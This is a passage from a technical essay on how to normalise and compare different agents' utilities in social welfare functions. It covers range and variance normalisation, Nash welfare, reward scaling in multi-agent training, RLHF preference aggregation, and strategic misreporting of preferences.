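Adding up these scores gives relative utilitarianism. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the payoffs are (4, 1) at Bach, (2, 2) at Stravinsky and (0, 0) if the agents go to different concerts. Agent 1's payoffs run from 0 to 4 and agent 2's from 0 to 2, so the scores are (1, 0.5) for Bach and (0.5, 1) for Stravinsky. The two concerts tie at 1.5, although Bach has the higher sum of raw payoffs. Multiplying all of agent 2's payoffs by 3 would not change the scores, because its range would triple too.

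*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms, applied to preferences over lotteries. The main change is to drop the part of the independence of irrelevant alternatives that makes the social ranking ignore how strong people's preferences are. Some such change is unavoidable if preferences are the only evidence, because the strength of a preference between two outcomes can be judged only by comparison with other outcomes.

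Those other outcomes then affect the choice. In the example from Hall and colleagues, new costs for a third outcome broke a tie between the first two. The same can happen in the concert game if agent 2 gets −2 when the agents go to different concerts. Its payoffs then run from −2 to 2, so for agent 2 Bach scores 0.75 and Stravinsky scores 1. The totals are 1.75 for Bach and 1.5 for Stravinsky, and the rule selects Bach. Agent 2 loses its preferred concert because it would suffer more from an outcome that neither agent wants. Similarly, an agent exposed to a possible catastrophe has little influence over choices between less serious outcomes.

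Computer scientists often normalise without much discussion. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, notes that studies of resource allocation usually assume that each agent's utilities for all the items add up to 1. These studies call the assumption standard or give one or two reasons for it. If an agent's utility for a bundle is the sum of its utilities for the items, the assumption is the same as range normalisation over all possible allocations, because the agent's worst outcome is to get nothing, with utility 0, and its best is to get everything, with utility 1.

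For learning agents, the designer must also find the ends of each range. This takes two extra training runs per agent, one in which the whole group tries to maximise V_i and one in which it tries to minimise it. Errors in these runs change the agents' weights. If the best policy is worth 2 to agent 2 but training finds only one worth 1.6, the designer divides by 1.6, and agent 2's units count 25 percent too much. This would break the tie between the concerts in favour of Stravinsky.

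### Which outcomes set the range

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the rule. One takes each agent's best and worst outcomes from those currently available (the menu), and the other takes them from all possible outcomes, available or not.

In an example from Pearce, someone must choose between two outcomes for five kindergarten children. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If x and y are the only outcomes that count, each of the four children scores 1 for x and 0 for y, and the fifth scores the reverse, so x has a total of 4 and y has 1. If outcomes in which one of the other children dies instead also count, and the extra toy is worth a ten-thousandth of each of the four children's new range, x still scores 4 but y scores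 nearly 5.

On a menu of two outcomes, the first version is majority voting, since every agent with a preference gives one outcome 1 and the other 0. It can therefore prefer x to y, y to z and z to x when it compares them in pairs. The second version avoids such cycles because the scale stays the same from one menu to the next. But someone has to decide which outcomes count as possible, and that decision affects the result. If a warehouse robot's worst possible outcome is a fire rather than a late parcel, its late parcels count for less.

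Peitler and Schlag prove that each version is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms, provided there are enough possible outcomes. Both sets include strong Pareto and anonymity, and both require the group's ranking to follow expected-utility theory. The menu version's ranking also doesn't depend on preferences over unavailable outcomes. Removing an outcome from the menu can change how this version ranks the others only if the removed outcome was some agent's best or worst on the menu. The second version's ranking never changes when the menu shrinks, but it can depend on an unavailable outcome if that outcome is some agent's best or worst of all possible outcomes.

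Developers who normalise separately also risk an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies compromise between agents that cannot communicate. It shows that if the effects of their choices add up, the agents must all maximise the same weighted sum of payoffs to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. For example, agent 1 can produce payoffs to agents 1 and 2 of either (3, 0) or (0, 2), and agent 2 can produce either (4, 0) or (0, 2). Agent 1 weights both agents equally and picks (3, 0). Agent 2 uses a different normalisation, which gives its own payoff three times the weight of agent 1's, and picks (0, 2). Together they get (3, 2), but they would have got (4, 2) if each had made the other choice. The paper argues for skipping normalisation and using a bargaining solution to pick a Pareto-optimal outcome directly.

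### Is the zero-one rule true?

Most supporters of range normalisation defend it as fair. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* (1995) that it is the only correct way to compare people's well-being if people are well off to the extent that the world matches their preferences. On this view, two people at the bottom of their rankings are equally badly off, because neither has any preferences satisfied.

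He supports this with a thought experiment. Jill is at the bottom of her preference ranking, and her preferences change to match Ira's, which leaves her at the bottom of his. Anyone who thinks Ira's bottom is lower than Jill's must say that the change made her worse off, even though her preferences are exactly as unsatisfied as before.

The argument needs preferences with a top and a bottom. If they have no limit, everyone is infinitely far from both ends, so their positions can't be compared. The argument also concerns a person's whole ranking, not just the options in one decision. As a result, people who can imagine great bliss come out worse off than people in the same circumstances who cannot, which is an odd conclusion that Hausman accepts.

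Hausman does not recommend the zero-one rule as a practical method. Critics such as Sen and Rawls had objected that two people with equally satisfied preferences need not be equally well off. Hausman agrees, and concludes that well-being cannot be the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. She adds that if unacceptable comparisons were enough to refute a theory of well-being, they would also refute other plausible theories.

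Software agents meet Hausman's condition better than people do. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, for example, every value lies between 0 and 100. But the result is no easier to accept. A program that plays noughts and crosses would get the same weight as a robot that delivers medicine, because each can fail or succeed completely at its task.

### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose rescaling every agent's payoffs to have the same variance instead of the same range. They mostly discuss how to weigh rival moral theories but intend the method for people as well. They want each party to have "equal say", so that none has more influence just because of how its numbers are distributed.

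Range normalisation depends only on each agent's highest and lowest rewards. Suppose there are ten outcomes. Agent 1 gets 1 from five of them and 0 from the rest. Agent 2 gets 1 from one, 0 from another, 0.6 from four and 0.4 from four. Both ranges are 1. But in a typical conflict, agent 1 has 1 unit at stake and agent 2 has 0.2, so it takes six agents like agent 2 to outweigh agent 1.

The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.24. Dividing by them turns the stakes into 2 and 0.83, so three agents like agent 2 are now enough. In a more extreme example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, someone has 99 percent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes each involve ten billion lives, and 1 percent confidence in an absolute ban on lying. With range normalisation, a lie is as bad under the ban as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so this person is not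 allowed to lie to a murderer to save their family.

They also reject two alternatives that Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned while criticising the zero-one rule. One equalises the distance from the worst outcome to the mean, and the other equalises the distance from the mean to the best. If one agent has a few terrible outcomes and many good ones, and a second has the same payoffs turned upside down, equal say seems to mean giving both agents the same weight, but each method favours one of them.

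Variance also has a weakness, because it depends on how many outcomes of each kind are listed. Suppose someone splits each of the eight middle outcomes above into two nearly identical versions. This makes the list more detailed but doesn't change anyone's preferences. Agent 1's standard deviation stays at 0.5, but agent 2's falls to 0.19, and two agents like agent 2 can now outvote agent 1.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore require a measure, which sets how much each possible option counts. They suggest using the decision-maker's prior probabilities, fixed before any evidence comes in, because a measure that changed with experience would keep changing the weights. They also prefer normalising once across all decisions to normalising separately for each. Separate normalisation produces cycles whatever statistic is used, and makes every decision equally important to everyone. They admit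 that a single normalisation is much harder to calculate.

Supporters of these methods may believe that people's stakes are equal, that unequal stakes should not give anyone more influence, or only that a group needs some scale to reach an agreement. A utility monster, whose preferences are far stronger than anyone else's, would be a counterexample only to the first claim.

### The Nash product and its starting point

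Nash welfare, the product of the agents' gains, needs no normalisation, since multiplying one agent's gains by 3 multiplies every product by 3 and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Kaneko and Nakamura, 1979) gives an axiomatic case for it. The paper assumes an "origin", an outcome that is among the worst for everyone, and measures each agent's gain from there. Its conditions are Pareto, anonymity, continuity and a version of independence in which the ranking of x and y may depend on how people compare them with the origin, but not with any other outcome. These conditions lead to the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product.

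This makes the choice of origin, or of disagreement point, very important. In the concert game, let d_1 and d_2 be the payoffs without an agreement. If a shared coin picks Bach with probability p, the product of the gains is

(2 + 2p − d_1)(2 − p − d_2),

which is largest at p = (2 + d_1 − 2d_2)/4, or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range.

| Disagreement point | Probability of Bach | V_1, V_2 |
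|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (they miss each other) | 0.5 | 3, 1.5 |
| 1.33, 0.67 (the mixed equilibrium) | 0.5 | 3, 1.5 |
| 1, 0 (agent 1 has a pleasant alternative) | 0.75 | 3.5, 1.25 |
| 0, 0.5 (agent 2 has one) | 0.25 | 2.5, 1.75 |
| −2, 0 (failure hurts agent 1) | 0 | 2, 2 |
| −2, −2 (failure hurts both) | 1 | 4, 1 |

The payoffs at the two concerts are the same in every row, but the solution ranges from one extreme to the other. The first two rows have the same solution only because the mixed equilibrium gives each agent a third of its best payoff.

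In the last row, the Nash solution coincides with the utilitarian one. When the origin is far away, small changes in payoffs hardly affect the ratio between the gains, so the product behaves like a weighted sum in which each agent's weight is one divided by its distance from the origin. With an origin of (−1,000, −1,000), the agents count equally and the solution is Bach. With (−1,000, −250), a unit for agent 2 counts about four times as much and the solution is Stravinsky. Range normalisation weights agents in nearly the same way, so a designer who picks a remote catastrophe as the origin is still comparing the agents' rewards.

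Engineers often have a more natural reference point. Hall and colleagues suggest a fallback policy, a minimal level of service or the system's performance during a failure. But the worst attainable outcome may change as the system does, and a controller that has information only about the effects of small adjustments cannot easily compute it.

An origin close to someone's actual payoff causes a different problem. Ng (1981) objects in *Bentham or Nash?* that a barely noticeable change for a very badly off person can outweigh enormous changes for others. If one agent's gain rises from 0.01 to 0.02, Nash welfare increases even if another agent's gain falls from 100 to 51.

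### Where the weighted sum and weighted equality agree

Shapley (1967) gives another way to look at the Nash solution in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*. He observes that bargainers compare utilities for two purposes, efficiency (maximising the total) and equity (sharing the gains fairly). Both require weights that convert the agents' payoffs into a common unit, and under most weights the efficient outcome differs from the equitable one.

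Multiplying agent 2's payoffs in the concert game by k, as in the previous section, amounts to giving agent 2 a weight of k and agent 1 a weight of 1. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), one policy can both maximise the weighted sum and equalise the weighted payoffs only if agent 2's weight is 2. That policy is the Nash solution, p = 0.5. More generally, the rate at which the agents can trade payoffs at the Nash solution equals the ratio of their gains, so the same weights maximise the weighted sum and equalise the weighted gains. Shapley used this idea to solve games with any number of players. The comparison of utilities is derived from the solution and doesn't have to be supplied beforehand.

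These weights measure what the agents can offer each other in one particular game, not how much they care. Suppose agent 2's payoff at the Bach concert falls from 1 to 0.5. The Nash solution moves to p = 1/6, with payoffs of about (2.33, 1.75), and the weight on agent 2 falls from 2 to 1.33. Each unit of agent 2's payoff now counts for less in every outcome, although only one outcome has become worse for it.

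### Money, time and energy

Many designers avoid utilities and add up something measurable, such as euros, minutes or kilowatt-hours. The previous section gave the condition of Hall and colleagues for the sum, which is that every agent's true payoff must change by the same amount per unit of the proxy. Maximin requires the same increasing function to connect proxy and true payoff for every agent. Nash welfare has the weakest requirement:

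proxy gain of agent i = λ_i × (true gain of agent i)^c.

The factor λ_i can differ between agents, but the exponent c must be the same for all. The product of the proxy gains is then a constant times the product of the true gains raised to the power c, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Suppose each of two farmers has a true gain equal to the square root of the number of units of water they receive. One plan gives them 9 and 1 units, and another gives them 5 and 4. The first plan provides more water in total (10 units against 9), but the second has the higher total true gain (4.24 against 4). The second plan also has the higher Nash product, whether it is calculated from water (20 against 9) or true gains (4.47 against 3).

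This fails if only one farmer has diminishing returns. Suppose the first farmer's gain equals the number of units that farmer receives, and the second farmer's gain equals the square root of the number they receive. The product of the units is then higher for (2, 9) than for (4, 4), by 18 to 16, but the product of the true gains is higher for (4, 4), by 8 to 6.

How a power cut is shared depends on both the welfare function and the proxy. Suppose two producers can each generate 4 units, the grid must cut 2 units in total, and each lost unit costs the first producer 1 and the second 3. A rule that minimises lost energy allows any split of the cut, but the total cost is lowest if the first producer bears all of it. Equal cuts impose costs of 1 and 3, whereas equal costs would require cuts of 1.5 and 0.5. The Nash rule with a benchmark of zero output leaves each producer with 3 units, whatever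 each lost unit costs. If a proxy fails its test, Hall and colleagues advise the designer to improve it, pick another benchmark or choose a function that needs less comparability.

### Scales hidden in training code

Programmers often rescale rewards to keep training stable, and with several agents this can change the objective. Dividing everyone's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change how outcomes rank by total reward, but dividing each agent's rewards by their own standard deviation is variance normalisation, even if the programmer didn't mean to compare the agents.

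The standard deviation usually comes from recent play, so it changes as the agents learn. Suppose the two concert-goers maximise the sum of their normalised payoffs. Recently they have met at Bach half of the time and at Stravinsky a tenth of the time, and otherwise missed each other. Their standard deviations are then 1.89 and 0.64, which gives Bach a total of 3.68 and Stravinsky 4.18, so the agents learn to prefer Stravinsky. Once the two frequencies have swapped, the standard deviations are 1.28 and 0.94, the totals swap too, and Bach has the higher total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wanted to avoid this instability by fixing the measure in advance.

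Normalising advantages has a similar effect. If the code scales each agent's advantages to unit variance before combining them, it multiplies each agent's welfare weight by a factor the designer did not choose.

Clipping is a cruder method, which commonly replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. Both concerts then give payoffs of (1, 1), so neither agent prefers one to the other any more. Unlike rescaling, clipping can change how an agent ranks policies, so the group may maximise welfare based on goals that differ from the agents' original ones.

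### Rewards inferred from choices

If nobody wrote down a reward function, a program can estimate one from people's choices. Developers of language models do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The standard statistical model is named after Bradley and Terry. The probability that someone prefers response a to response b is

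1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))),

where R is that person's reward. A difference of 1 corresponds to choosing a 73 percent of the time, 2 to 88 percent and 3 to 95 percent.

The formula contains only differences, so the data cannot determine where a person's zero lies. The unit comes from the assumption that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If two people care equally about a difference of 2 but one person's choices are twice as noisy, that person chooses a only 73 percent of the time and the estimated difference is 1. Summing the estimates then gives that person half the weight of the other.

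Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, apply welfare functions to such estimates. Their data come from several parties, each a person or a group with lasting preferences, and they train one policy for all of them. In their opening example, half the population assigns rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 to responses A, B and C, and the other half assigns 0, 1/2 and 1. If the program pools all the comparisons, the three responses look equally good. If it keeps the parties separate, Nash and maximin welfare both select B, which gives each party 1/2, while the sum of rewards is still the same for all three responses. They assume that both parties' rewards run from 0 to 1, so the rewards are already range-normalised.

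In the full method, the program first estimates every party's rewards together, assuming that the parties weigh a small number of shared features differently. It then chooses the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data, which stops it from relying on responses that few people have compared. Zhong and colleagues prove that the loss of welfare shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the loss takes four times as much data.

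Sharing information helps when there are many parties. With 1,000 features, and ignoring constant factors, the bound on squared error is 1,000 for separate estimates. If three shared features are enough, the bound is about 70 with 1,000 parties but about 2,500 with only 25, which is worse than for separate estimates.

Zhong and colleagues add the same constant C_0 to everyone's rewards to make them all positive, as the Nash product requires. The constant cancels out when one person's rewards for two responses are compared, but they point out that it can change which policy is best. Suppose response X has estimated rewards of (1, −0.8) and response Y has (0, 0). With C_0 = 3, the products are 4 × 2.2 = 8.8 for X and 9 for Y. With C_0 = 6, they are 36.4 and 36, so X now has the higher product. The constant works like a disagreement point, and a large one again makes Nash welfare rank responses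 much as the sum does.

Adding the same constant to every party's rewards does not change which option maximin chooses, but adding different constants can. Adding 1 to the second party's rewards alone would fit the data equally well, but the smaller reward would then be 0.2 for X and 0 for Y, and maximin would switch from Y to X. The guarantees of Zhong and colleagues hold for whatever scale the designer has fixed, so they cannot be used to choose between scales.

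In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to estimate only the average utility of a population. They set each person's zero by assuming an "outside option" worth 0 to everyone, and the unit by assuming equal noise across people. Their main finding is that ordinary RLHF, which fits a single reward function to everyone's choices, does not recover this average.

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a new response to the outside option by 1 unit, and 30 percent prefer the outside option by 10. The average utility of the new response is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. But 73 percent of the first group and almost nobody in the second choose it, or about 51 percent of people overall, so the fitted reward is slightly positive. The strength of the minority's preference has a limited effect because they can at most choose the outside option every time. Aouad and colleagues show that, under certain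 assumptions about the data, ordinary RLHF gives people less weight the more consistent their choices are.

Their remedy, the sign estimator, fits a reward function whose ranking agrees with as many individual choices as possible. Each choice counts equally, however large the fitted difference in reward. The estimator recovers the ranking by average utility if individual deviations from the average are symmetric, so that strong feelings in one direction balance those in the other. On data from simulated people modelled on real ones, it disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8 percent of pairs, compared with 12 percent for ordinary RLHF. In the example above, it makes the same mistake as RLHF because the majority prefers the option with lower average utility and the deviations are not symmetric. It also doesn't recover individual utilities, so a designer could not use it for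 Nash or maximin welfare.

### Agents and owners that misreport

Normalisation removes the simplest way to cheat, since an agent gains nothing by multiplying all its numbers by 10. But an agent can still misreport its payoffs from outcomes between its best and worst. Suppose agent 1's normalised payoffs from three outcomes are 1, 0.8 and 0, and agent 2's are 0.2, 0.7 and 1. The totals are 1.2, 1.5 and 1, so the second outcome wins. If agent 1 reports 0.4 instead of 0.8, the second total falls to 1.1 and the first outcome wins, which raises agent 1's true payoff from 0.8 to 1.

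A better formula cannot stop agents from lying about their rewards. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, every normalisation that leads to Pareto-optimal choices can be exploited by lying unless it makes one party a dictator. Hall and colleagues recommend measured proxies partly because they avoid false reports, but the proxies have to track the true payoffs closely enough.

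Preference data are open to manipulation too. Zhong and colleagues assume that annotators answer honestly, but they cite later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) showing that methods like theirs can reward dishonest answers. In the example with responses X and Y, party 1 prefers X by 1 unit, so an honest annotator picks it over Y 73 percent of the time. With C_0 = 3, Nash welfare then selects Y. If the annotator instead picks X 88 percent of the time, the estimated rewards for X become (2, −0.8), X's product rises to 11, and X wins. Nash welfare is normally immune to this kind of exaggeration, but not here, because C_0 stays the same when party 1's rewards double.
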